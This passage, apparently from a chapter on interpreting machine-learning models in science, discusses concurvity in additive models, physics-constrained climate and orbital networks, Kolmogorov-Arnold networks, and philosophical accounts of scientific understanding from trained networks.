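| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.49 to 1.51 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | −0.59 to 2.59 |

At a correlation of 0.99, a model that predicts well can have the wrong sign for x₁.

A larger sample removes concurvity that arises by chance, as when a flexible network finds functions of two independent inputs that happen to agree at every training point. If one input is a function of the other, no amount of data removes the concurvity. In simulations where one input was an image that perfectly encoded the other, Pfeuffer and colleagues found that the estimated effect of the image never converged to the true effect.

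In practice the ambiguity can be mild. Di Cecco compared the curves from four ways of fitting an exactly additive model to California Housing and found that they agreed very closely, even though some were smooth and others were made of steps.

### Seven inputs and two accounts of the data

Zhang, Martinelli and John use a simulation that Kovács devised in 2022 to show how different two good models can be. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the remaining variables follow from them:

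X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise

X₅ = X₃² + noise

X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise

X₇ = X₁X₂ + noise

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the inputs and 0.5 in Y, so even a perfect model would have an error of 0.5. They trained neural additive models on three sets of inputs, five times each:

| Inputs | Error on new data (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
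| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

X₅ is almost the same as X₃², so a curve close to X₃⁶ can replace X₅³. The two models therefore differ in whether X₅ or X₃ matters, although the second looks like the correct one because only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the equation for Y.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to say which answer is right. If the question is which variables enter the equation for Y, I would say the data favour X₅, because with perfectly fitted curves the two errors would be 0.500 and about 0.5025. But that gap is only about a quarter of the variation between training runs.

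### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to prevent concurvity during training. They minimise

prediction error + λ × average of |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)| over all pairs

where a larger λ penalises correlated curves more heavily. The reasoning is that the variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms equals the sum of their variances. Uncorrelated curves can therefore cancel out completely only if each of them is constant.

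Penalising correlation between the curves does not make them unique. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical and normally distributed around zero. Then x₁ + x₂² and x₁² + x₂ make the same predictions, and the two curves are uncorrelated in both models. In an experiment with identical inputs, Siems and colleagues found that the penalised model tended to rely on one input or the other, with no natural preference. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and only x₁ affected the outcome, the model was more likely to choose x₁.

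On California Housing, the penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05, while the prediction error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. Across 60 training runs, the importance of each input generally varied less than without the penalty. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, hardly changed. But for strongly correlated pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importances fell into two clusters, because the penalty favors models that rely on one input of the pair.

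Siems and colleagues also ran the seven-variable simulation, treating X₁, X₅ and X₆ as the correct inputs. With the penalty, these were the three most important inputs in the best-fitting run, whereas X₅ had ranked fifth without it. But X₂, which is not in the equation for Y, had an importance of 0.070, close to X₅'s 0.088.

Zhang and colleagues offer a counterexample in which x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9 and

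f = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

As they increased the penalty, the learned curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, so it remained hard to tell what either input contributed. They suggest penalising every kind of dependence instead. They also describe the single-input effects in this function as sloping downwards, but that depends on how we write it. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the same function is

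f = 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5|x₁ − x₂|

and now both single-input terms slope upwards.

A more basic problem is that the correct curves may be correlated, and a stricter penalty would not solve this. If y = x₁ + x₂ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, so do the true curves, and a strong penalty pushes the model away from them. Pfeuffer and colleagues make this objection in general form. If age changes the brain and the brain changes the risk of a disease, forcing the brain's estimated effect to be uncorrelated with age removes a real part of that effect.

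### Reporting every model that fits

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts a collection of good models instead of one. Researchers call the set of all models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that approximate this set for additive models with few inputs. They describe the set with ellipsoids, one for each choice of inputs, and use the approximation to study how important a variable is across all the good models.

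The straight-line example shows why an ellipsoid is a natural shape. If the fitted slopes differ from the true ones by u and v, the extra error is u² + v² + 2ρuv, so the pairs (u, v) with extra error below a given limit fill an ellipse. When ρ is near 1, the ellipse is long and thin, so the data determine the sum of the slopes well but their difference poorly. A researcher can report both facts.

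Someone still has to choose how much extra error is acceptable, and a wider tolerance allows more disagreement among the models in the set. These models use only the measured inputs, so their agreement does not rule out an unmeasured cause. Zhang and colleagues think a single model may be enough for automating decisions, where people mainly need predictable behaviour, but not for understanding the data comprehensively.

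### Simple models and readable models

Even if the curves were unique, people might not understand the model. In *ML interpretability*, Tim Räz (2024) argues that interpretability comes in degrees and has no single scale. It decreases with the number of inputs, the size of the model, and the complexity of its curves and interactions, and reducing one of these can increase another. For example, a decision tree with interactions among several inputs may be easy to follow when it is small but can become unreadable as it grows, even though each step is simple.

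Räz attributes the interpretability of additive models to their formula, which shows that each input contributes separately, and then to plots, which show what each input contributes. A linear model is easier to interpret because it behaves the same way everywhere, whereas a reader has to inspect the whole of each curve in an additive model.

Räz sets aside whether a model is true of the world, and he treats sensitivity to the choice of inputs as part of that question. By his account, the two three-input models in the simulation would therefore be about equally interpretable, although they differ on X₃ and X₅.

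### When provable explanations are hard to compute

Some questions about an additive model are hard to answer even when the full formula is known. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies several, including how to find the smallest sufficient set of inputs. A set is sufficient if fixing its inputs guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other inputs take.

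Additivity can make it easy to find a set of inputs that is sufficient for a decision. Suppose a model approves a loan when its total is at least 0, and an applicant's total is 3. Changing the four inputs could lower the total by at most 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. If we fix the first input, the others can lower the total by only 2.9, so the first input is sufficient by itself. In general, we fix the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the total most, until the rest cannot reverse the decision.

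The difficult step is finding the lowest point of each curve. If an input has only a few possible values, we can try them all. If the curve is a spline, which consists of simple polynomial pieces, we can calculate its minimum. For a neural network, the problem is hard in the worst case, even with one continuous input. "Hard" means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The table summarises the results.

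| Question | Few possible values per input | Continuous inputs, splines | Continuous inputs, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest inputs whose change could reverse the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a numerical prediction | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for a yes-no decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Whether an input can ever affect a decision | Hard | Easy | Hard |

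Grouping continuous inputs into a few ranges puts a model in the first column. Once the inputs are grouped, rounding the model's coefficients can also make the Shapley values for yes-no decisions manageable to compute.

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice for a neural additive model, because each of its networks is small. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use a verifier, a program that can prove a network's output stays within set limits. Their algorithm narrows down the minimum of each curve until it can rank the inputs, then searches the ranking for the smallest sufficient set. The number of checks in this search grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas a general network can require exponentially many. They also warn that a plot drawn from sampled points may miss a narrow dip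 that would reverse a decision.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that interactions make finding the smallest sufficient set as hard as it is for general networks, even if every joint term has at most some fixed number of inputs. They find the problem manageable when the joint terms are few and overlap little, or when the set must pass a stricter test that lets each term use its own value for a shared input. This test never accepts an insufficient set, but it can reject a sufficient one. Suppose two terms share x₂ and contribute −2 and 3 when x₂ = 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The total is always 1, but the test also considers −2 − 2 = −4 and so rejects the set.

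Each of these proofs applies to only one model. If x₂ = |x₁| in all the data, one model may use only x₁ and another only x₂, yet both make the same predictions on every real case. The smallest sufficient set is then {x₁} for the first model and {x₂} for the second, and both proofs are correct.

### What deleting a curve measures

Deleting a curve removes exactly that curve's contribution to the model's output, but deleting the curve for the same input from another model that fits equally well may change the output differently. This matters for Agarwal's proposal to train a model with race as an input and then delete the curve for race. The deletion removes the whole effect of race only if training assigned all of it to this curve. With strong concurvity, the curves for other inputs may contain part of the effect of race.

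Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that leaving an input out before training measures something else, because the rest of the model learns whatever part of the omitted input's effect it can predict.

Neither procedure necessarily shows what would happen if someone changed the input in the world. In the seven-variable simulation, with X₂ set to 0 and the noise ignored, raising X₃ from 0 to 1 also raises X₅ from 0 to 1, which adds 1 to Y. X₄ and X₆ rise from 0 to 1 as well, which adds 2 sin(1), or about 1.7, so Y rises by about 2.7. The curve for X₃ accounts for about 1 of this in the model with X₁, X₃ and X₆, and the model with X₁, X₅ and X₆ has no curve for X₃. Comparing the two models would show that they disagree, but to get 2.7 we need the equations that link the inputs to one another, which an additive model of Y does not contain.

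## Scientific networks whose parts have an assigned meaning

Some scientific networks contain equations that link their quantities. Their designers build a physical law, a geometry or a whole process model into one part of the network and train the rest. The designers therefore know what that part is for before anyone removes it, but they rarely know this about a layer or neuron in an ordinary network.

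### Conservation laws in the last layers

Most climate models are too coarse to simulate convection, the rising air that forms many clouds. Researchers have trained neural networks on finer simulations to replace the usual cloud formulas, but these networks can create or destroy energy and water. In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019) warn that even an error of about 1 watt per square metre matters, because the extra heating from carbon dioxide is about that size.

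Their network receives 304 numbers that describe a column of air and predicts 218 that describe what clouds do to it, such as the heating and moistening at each of 30 levels. The predictions should obey four laws, which conserve energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation. In one version, the trained part of the network predicts only 214 of the numbers, and four fixed layers calculate the others from the laws. For sunlight, the calculation is

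sunlight absorbed by the surface = sunlight entering at the top − sunlight absorbed by the air

The layer has no weights to train. If 300 watts per square metre enter at the top and the air absorbs 70, the layer returns 230.

Beucler and colleagues compared this built-in version with a network that predicts all 218 numbers freely, and with networks that pay a penalty for breaking the laws. The penalised networks minimise

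α × violation + (1 − α) × squared error

They trained every version on a simulated planet covered by ocean, then tested it on that planet and on one with a sea surface 4°C warmer. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Version | Error, training climate | Violation, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 295 | 28 | 747 | 265 |
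| Unconstrained network | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Penalised, α = 0.01 | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Penalised, α = 0.5 | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Built-in laws | 169 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 567 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The unconstrained network did worst of the four in the warmer climate and violated the conservation laws there by an enormous amount. But better conservation did not always mean better predictions. The lightly penalised network had the lowest error in the warmer climate despite a violation of 2,000. The network with the laws built in satisfied them almost perfectly but did worse than both penalised networks.

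O'Loughlin and colleagues write that the unconstrained network did best in the training climate, but in this table the lightly penalised one is slightly better. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a difference of 2 means little. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) used more training data in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* and found errors of 149 for the unconstrained network, 151 for the lightly penalised one and 152 for the built-in one. In the training climate, then, enforcing the laws barely changes the average error.

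### Moving the laws outside the network

Beucler and colleagues trained five networks without a built-in conservation layer to predict only the 214 numbers, then calculated the other four outside the network. These networks satisfy the conservation laws as exactly as the networks with the layer built in. This experiment is more useful than ablating the layer by setting its output to zero, which would make the climate model treat the surface as absorbing no sunlight.

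In each pair, the errors on the 214 numbers differed by no more than 3 per cent. The total errors were equally close, although the built-in version was always slightly better. The errors on the numbers calculated from the laws differed much more. In one pair, the squared error for moistening at the level chosen for this calculation was 44 when the layer was present during training and 240 when the team added the calculation afterwards.

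The leftover number must offset the errors in all the others. Suppose a law fixes the total heating, and the network overestimates the heating by 1 at each of 29 levels. The thirtieth level must then be 29 too low. Training with the layer in place penalises this error, so the network can learn to reduce the errors at the other levels.

A law also constrains a total without fixing its parts. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in two heating rates whose sum is known, then

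(e₁ + e₂)² = e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂ = 0

Both errors can be large as long as they are opposite. In line with this, the built-in network was the most accurate for the combined heating and moistening in the energy law, but not for the separate quantities within it. It also made larger errors at whichever level the team chose to calculate from the law. This pattern results from the network's design and is not a feature of convection. Giving the chosen level more weight in training can remove it, but somewhat increases the total error.

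O'Loughlin and colleagues count this as component-level understanding, because the energy layer is "obviously" why the built-in network predicts the combined quantity best. They concede that a network can perform well without having the laws in its architecture, but they trust the built-in version more and compare the penalised network to a climate model whose output has been corrected afterwards.

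That comparison seems unfair to the penalised network, because the penalty influences all its weights during training and nothing corrects its output later. The five networks with an added calculation fit the description better, and they were almost as accurate as the built-in ones. The layer fully explains why the energy balances and partly explains why the combined quantity is accurate. It does not explain the improvement in the warmer climate, since networks without it improved more. Its success is also not evidence that the atmosphere conserves energy, because the designers assumed that from the start.

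### Kawamleh's objection

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* (2021), the philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh objects to replacing physically based cloud schemes with neural networks. Conventional schemes represent cloud processes at least indirectly, but Kawamleh argues that the networks do not represent them at all. In this view, that is why the networks often fail in unfamiliar conditions, and it makes climate predictions less reliable.

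Conservation layers do not resolve the objection, because they restrict what convection can do to a column of air without describing how the air rises or how droplets form. They also leave the practical problem unsolved. In *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020) found that networks with conservation laws built in and networks penalised for violating them both failed in the tropics of the warmer planet, overestimating moistening by as much as a factor of five.

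The team's remedy is a partial reply to Kawamleh. The amount of water vapour that air can hold rises exponentially with temperature, so vapour levels in the warmer tropics were higher than those in the networks' training data. The team therefore replaced specific humidity, the mass of vapour in each kilogram of air, with relative humidity, which changes much less as the climate warms. They also rescaled the outputs by the energy that the surface supplies to the air. Both changes greatly improved the predictions, although some errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer climate.

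The improved network had no new part that represented a cloud process, so unfamiliar inputs must have caused much of the failure. Beucler and colleagues add that training on both climates would be the simplest solution, but they avoided it because forecasters have to predict a future climate from observations of the present one.

The rescaling worked only because people already understood the physics of water vapour, as Kawamleh could reply. This supports the conclusion that knowledge of a process helps researchers choose the right variables, but not the stronger conclusion that the network needs a part for each process. Representing a process also doesn't guarantee success in a new climate. The newer cloud schemes in CESM2 represented cloud physics better than the old ones, but the model still simulated an ice age that was far too cold.

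### Waves that fit a sphere

The spherical transform that stabilized a weather network also has a clear purpose. In Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, each main layer breaks a weather map into waves that fit a globe, multiplies them by trained numbers that set how much each wave matters, and reassembles the map. The geometry guarantees that rotating the input to such a layer rotates its output in the same way.

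Forecasts for 5 to 10 days ahead were about equally accurate with flat and spherical transforms. But the comparable flat network remained stable for only 25 days, against more than a year for the spherical one. Testing the swap only on ordinary weather forecasts would have missed this difference.

Bonev and colleagues also trained four small networks on a simplified system, a thin layer of fluid on a rotating sphere. Two used linear filters, which multiply the waves by trained numbers, and two used nonlinear ones. The table gives their relative errors, in thousandths, after ten simulated hours.

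| Filter | Flat transform | Spherical transform |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Nonlinear | 9.8 | 15.6 |

The spherical transform reduced the error by 27 per cent with the linear filter and increased it by 59 per cent with the nonlinear one. If this holds over repeated training runs, the two components interact strongly, and the spherical transform improves forecasts only in networks with a suitable filter. The nonlinear filter may break the rotational symmetry that the transform was meant to provide.

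The design has spread despite this. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) lists several weather and climate models that use it, including one that combines spherical waves with layers for local features.

### Forces between planets

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, gave their network parts that correspond to the terms of a mechanical theory. It models 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each of the 465 pairs, one shared subnetwork receives the displacement between the two bodies and a trainable number for each body, and it outputs a vector. A fixed formula does the rest:

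acceleration of body i = (sum of the vectors acting on i) / vᵢ

where vᵢ is the trainable number for body i. The vectors acting on the two members of a pair are always equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. Dividing by vᵢ imposes the second law, force = mass × acceleration. From 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals, training had to find the vectors and the 30 unknown values of v. The Sun's value was fixed at 1, since otherwise doubling every vector and every v would change nothing.

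The third law makes v a mass because it requires the two accelerations within a pair to be in the ratio vⱼ to vᵢ, as they are for real masses. Without it, the subnetwork could output a different vector for each direction and use its input vᵢ to cancel the division by vᵢ. The trainable numbers could then be arbitrary labels for the bodies.

After training, Lemos and colleagues isolated the shared subnetwork and used symbolic regression, an automated search through formulas, to describe what it had learned. The search weighed accuracy against simplicity, and the best of more than a hundred million candidates had the form of Newton's law:

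force = G m₁m₂ / r²

They then replaced the subnetwork with the formula. The predicted orbits improved even with the old values of v. Refitting those values cut the average error in the masses from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent and made the predictions as good as those of Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

This replacement experiment is unusually informative because the subnetwork has known inputs and a single output with an assigned meaning, so a formula can replace it while everything else stays the same. The improvement also shows that the formula did more than imitate the subnetwork, since a perfect imitation would have reproduced the subnetwork's errors.

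As in Newton's theory, we can also delete one vector, such as Jupiter's pull on the Earth, without changing the others. Zero is a natural reference value here because it means no force. But the designers guaranteed this independence by summing the vectors. The network could not have represented a force that depended on three bodies jointly, so its additive form is not evidence that gravity is additive. The network learned from the data how the force depends on distance and mass.

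Even that evidence is less direct than it looks, because the positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them using equations of motion that already include gravity and are fitted to observations. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known law from realistic orbits. Lemos and colleagues present it as a test of the method and stress that it depended on prior knowledge, including two of Newton's laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction.

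Assigning a meaning to a parameter does not ensure that the data determine its value. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration because the gravitational force on it is proportional to that mass, so the network can learn the mass only from the body's effect on others. Venus has no moons, and Phoebe, a small moon of Saturn, barely affects its neighbours, so the estimates of their masses were poor. The less a body affected others, the larger the error tended to be, and the correlation between effect and error strengthened from −0.64 to −0.87 after the formula replaced the subnetwork.

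### Soil carbon and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Lemos and colleagues could check their estimates of the planets' masses against known values, but soil scientists cannot do the same for many of the quantities in their models. A typical model divides soil carbon into pools and tracks the flow between them, but the flow rates vary from place to place and are hard to measure.

*Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) joins a trained network, called the encoder, to an existing soil model with 140 pools. The encoder uses local conditions such as climate and soil type to predict hidden parameters such as rates of flow. A fixed layer keeps each parameter within a plausible range. The soil model then calculates the expected carbon at each depth, and training compares this with measurements.

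For the encoder, the team used a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN). In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies by a trained number and each neuron applies a fixed curve. In a KAN, each connection applies a trained curve and the neurons only add. A KAN with one layer is therefore an additive model, and one with two layers feeds the outputs of several additive models into another:

output = b + Σₕ Φₕ(Σⱼ φₕⱼ(xⱼ))

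Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who proved that sums and functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables.

The two-branch formula 2a + 3b + 4ab shows how this works. No one-layer KAN can represent it, because of the product. But if the first layer calculates p = a + b and q = a − b, the formula becomes

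(2.5p + p²) + (−0.5q − q²)

The interaction between a and b is now a sum of two separate curves. With a = b = 1, p is 2 and q is 0, so the first curve contributes 9 and the second contributes nothing. We could delete either curve without affecting the other. However, removing a from both p and q still lowers the output by 6, because a and b still interact. Plots of all the curves in a KAN describe the network completely, but they may not separate the effects of the original inputs.

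*KAN 2.0* (2024), a preprint of a paper in *Physical Review X*, proposes using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in science, partly to reveal modular structure. Fan and colleagues use its method to score each connection's importance and concentrate that importance in a few connections, and they add a penalty that favours smooth curves. In *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), Faroughi and colleagues list computational demands, tuning and the lack of theoretical guarantees among the remaining problems. Fan and colleagues also found their encoder somewhat sensitive to its starting weights.

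### Good predictions from wrong parameters

Fan and colleagues first used simulated data, for which they knew the hidden parameters. One test concerned the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem breathes out:

respiration = R × Q^((t − 15)/10)

where t is the temperature in °C, R is the base rate, which depends on sunlight, and Q is the factor by which respiration grows with every 10°C of warming. Suppose Q is really 2 but the model learns 1.5. It can still predict perfectly if its estimate of R equals the true value times (2/1.5)^((t − 15)/10). At 25°C, R is then a third too high. The part of the model labelled "base rate" has absorbed some of the effect of temperature, and no measurement of respiration alone can reveal it. The preference for few connections helps here, because it pushes the encoder to leave temperature out of R.

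The next table compares the R² of a KAN encoder with that of an ordinary network in the same position. R² is the share of the variation that a model predicts, so 1 is perfect.

| Simulated test | Encoder | R² for observable quantities | R² for hidden parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration, linear base rate | Ordinary network | 0.976 | 0.941 |
| | One-layer KAN | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Respiration, V-shaped base rate | Ordinary network | 0.961 | 0.949 |
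| | Two-layer KAN | 0.961 | 0.993 |
| Soil carbon | Ordinary network | 0.995 | 0.721 |
| | One-layer KAN | 0.999 | 0.989 |

In the soil test, another ordinary encoder, which used a curved function to limit the parameters, scored 0.996 for the observable carbon but only 0.226 for the hidden parameters. Its predictions were accurate even though its parameters were mostly wrong, so accurate predictions alone were not a good enough reason to trust the parameters.

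The simulated soil data suited the one-layer KAN because the true relationships were additive and sparse, the form that this KAN is designed to fit. Fan and colleagues used about a fifth of the 40 possible links between ten inputs and four parameters, and gave each link a simple curve. They also set the soil model's other 17 parameters to default values because the data constrain them poorly. A one-layer KAN had the wrong form for the V-shaped base rate, and the R² for respiration fell to 0.651, so a mistake of this kind would have been noticeable.

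With real soil measurements, the ordinary encoder scored 0.589, the one-layer KAN 0.582 and the two-layer KAN 0.571. These differences are much smaller than the variation between test regions. Nobody has measured the true hidden parameters, so the main support for the KAN's version is that its curves agree with ecological knowledge. This agreement is some evidence, but if current knowledge is wrong, the model could be wrong in the same way.

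Replacing a hidden parameter in the soil model has a clear meaning, such as faster decay in one pool. Even so, the effects need not add up. If a single pool receives carbon at a steady rate I and loses a fraction k each year, it settles at

carbon = I / k

With an inflow of I = 100 and a loss rate of k = 0.1, the carbon pool holds 1,000 units at steady state. Doubling the inflow adds 1,000 units and doubling the loss rate removes 500, but doubling both changes nothing. So although the two parameters represent different processes and can be altered separately, neither accounts for a fixed share of the 1,000 units. A plausible alternative loss rate is a better reference value than zero, because with k = 0 the carbon would grow without limit.

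### Matching layers to brain areas

Neuroscientists often assign meanings to layers after training. They show the same pictures to an image classifier and to an animal or a person, and fit a linear formula that predicts each recorded brain response from the activations in one layer:

response ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Researchers then test the formula on new pictures and match each brain area to the layer that best predicts its activity. Early layers tend to match early visual areas, and later layers tend to match areas that respond to whole objects.

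This kind of match is a correlation and provides little information about the layer's components. The formula can recover a quantity equally well from one neuron or from a mixture of several, and ablation would affect these two cases differently. As with any decoder, recovering a quantity also does not show that the network uses it.

An intervention can test whether the matched parts do the same job. A researcher could ablate the units that best predict an area's responses to faces, and check whether the network becomes worse at recognising faces but not cars. Another experiment could temporarily silence that area in an animal and test the same two abilities. If the deficits matched, the two parts would probably have similar roles, which similar activity alone cannot establish. The comparison would still depend on the reference value that replaces the ablated units' activity. Silencing an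 area suppresses its activity, so zero may be a closer equivalent than the average, even if zero causes more spoofing in the network.

Matching deficits would not show that the two systems compute in the same way, because many mechanisms for recognising faces would fail at faces when damaged. To test whether they do, researchers would need to compare more specific interventions, such as changing the activity that represents one facial feature in both systems and checking whether their responses change in the same way.

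### Networks without assigned parts

The planetary network had separate parts for forces and masses. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a network that learned about gravity with no form imposed on its equations. It captured the correct dynamics, but its internal variables were mixtures of the distance r and the velocity dr/dt.

Setting one of these variables to zero would change both distance and velocity without removing either. Training did not favor keeping the two apart, because the later parts of the network can undo any mixture that can be undone and make the same predictions. Networks with assigned parts can also mix variables in their hidden layers. Lemos and colleagues gave a meaning to the output of the shared subnetwork but not to its neurons, and the 214 freely predicted numbers in the convection network also come from hidden layers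 without assigned roles. Replacing a force or a conservation layer therefore lets us learn about that part, but not about the ordinary layers that feed it.

Physicists could recognise the mixture in the gravity example because they already knew that distance and velocity describe the motion. Researchers can sometimes identify quantities in a larger network too, by proposing a quantity, finding the subspace that carries it and testing that subspace with ablation. But GraphCast has 512 numbers at each mesh point, and meteorologists have no complete list of the quantities that those numbers should represent. Even with such a list, they could not assume that GraphCast represents each quantity separately, because its training does not require it to.

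## From a separable component to an explanation of the world

Ablation can help show why storms deepen in GraphCast's forecasts. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such findings can also explain why real storms deepen, and about what a scientist needs for an explanation besides a network that predicts well.

### Five conditions for understanding why

Claus Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), imagines a scientist who trains a network on weather data without using much meteorology. The network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. To decide whether the scientist now understands why the storm occurred, Beisbart proposes five conditions, modelled on the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief:

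- **Explanation:** the scientist has an argument that leads to the storm. It contains a law, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that unifies many phenomena, and nothing irrelevant.
- **Correctness:** the explanation is true, or at least fits the important data. It may be highly idealised.
- **Acceptance:** the scientist believes the explanation or accepts it in some weaker way.
- **Ability:** the scientist can draw inferences from it, such as what would have happened in drier air.
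- **Justification:** the scientist has good reasons for accepting it.

A forecast does have the form of an argument:

1. The temperature, pressure and other inputs now have the values x.
2. Later values depend on present ones as the network's function f specifies.
3. Therefore the later values will be f(x).

Everything the network learned is in line 2. That line may be true, but it isn't a known law and it doesn't identify a cause or a mechanism. It may predict a storm without explaining it, as a falling barometer does. Line 2 might break down into smaller claims that include laws, but someone who has only trained and run the network can't tell. We know that an ordinary weather simulation includes laws because programmers wrote approximations of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion into it.

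The other conditions then also fail, since nobody can accept, justify or use an explanation they don't have. The scientist may believe that the network contains an explanation without knowing what it is. The scientist can also change the input and run the network again to answer a what-if question. Beisbart grants that this gives some understanding of how things in the atmosphere are connected. But it doesn't give an understanding of why the storm occurred, because the answers don't come from an explanation the scientist knows.

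If a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of phenomena, its success might be evidence that it contains an explanation. Beisbart has no objection to this reasoning in principle, but thinks present networks cover too narrow a range and may succeed by picking up correlations.

Studying components matters most for breaking down line 2. Researchers have to describe what parts of the network do in terms of the target system and show that the network uses those parts to make its predictions. Beisbart cites the ablation experiments of Meyes and colleagues as a way to show this. Ablation therefore helps with the first condition, but it can't show that the resulting explanation is correct.

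### Explanation in, explanation out

Beisbart describes the network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from planetary orbits as a case of "explanation in, explanation out". The network seems to be a counterexample because it clearly contained an explanation, but researchers could recognise that explanation only because they had built two of Newton's other laws into the network. Their analysis showed that certain numbers in the network matched gravitational forces, and the researchers themselves had to interpret those numbers as forces.

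The criticism is fair, but the slogan overstates how much prior knowledge contributed. The researchers used it to decide where to look for the rule relating gravity to distance, but they derived the rule itself from the data.

Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, discuss networks that received much less guidance. Physicists train networks to separate collisions that produced a particle of interest from the background. An important clue is the particle's mass, which they calculate from the particles it decays into. For two light, fast particles with energies E₁ and E₂ that fly apart at an angle θ, the formula is

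mass² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

in units where the speed of light is 1. Two particles with 62.5 units of energy each, flying in opposite directions, give a mass of 125. So do particles with energies of 100 and 78.1 at right angles. No single input carries the mass, and setting either energy to zero makes it zero.

Boge and de Regt report that some networks gained nothing when physicists gave them such calculated quantities alongside the basic measurements. In another study, Chang and colleagues weighted the collisions so that every mass was equally common, which removed the telltale bump from the data. A previously successful network then failed badly. This is good evidence that the network had learned to compute the mass, though it doesn't show whether a separable component held it. Chang's team knew to remove the mass because physicists already had the concept. Boge and de Regt point out that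 without the concept, it is unclear whether anyone would notice what information was missing.

A network could therefore use a quantity for which people have no concept, and physicists might discover something without understanding it. De Regt holds that we understand a phenomenon only through an explanation based on an intelligible theory. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. Finding a useful but unfamiliar quantity inside a network does not give them that ability.

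Attempts to find new phenomena with little theory have also had problems. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. One trained on familiar jets (sprays of particles) should reconstruct unfamiliar jets badly, which would reveal them. This worked in simulations where jets from top quarks served as the anomalies. Finke and colleagues then trained an autoencoder on top-quark jets and used the original training jets as the anomalies. It did "worse than picking anomalies randomly". It had apparently learned to reconstruct simple images, and top-quark jets are more complex. As with a double dissociation, only the reverse test could rule out the possibility that the first result merely reflected a difference in difficulty. Boge and de Regt conclude that physicists can make the method more reliable by using expectations about what an anomaly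 looks like, but then it depends on theory again.

### Link uncertainty

Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is usually link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her main illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coins stand for two groups of people on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. This shows how mild individual preferences could produce segregation. To claim that they did so in a real city, we need evidence about the people who live there. Researchers began to collect such evidence only many years later, and it gave the model limited support. The model was easy to understand all along, so the obstacle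 to explaining real segregation must have been the lack of evidence linking the model to real cities.

Sullivan adds that we can often ignore how a program carries out a step. A computer can find 7! by multiplying upwards from 1 or by repeatedly reducing the problem to a smaller factorial. A climate scientist who needs the answer, 5,040, doesn't have to know which method it used. Engineers design software in modules partly so that nobody has to know how every part works.

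Räz and Beisbart objected that Sullivan's examples of networks do not explain how anything actually comes about, a point Beisbart repeats in the later paper. They also rejected the comparison with factorials. We can define a factorial in one line and so check any program that computes it, but we have no such definition for recognising handwritten digits. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and we know the correct answers only for the tiny fraction that people have labelled. This also limits what we can take from software engineering. A module can safely remain a black box if we know what it is supposed to do, but we don't know that about a component of a trained network.

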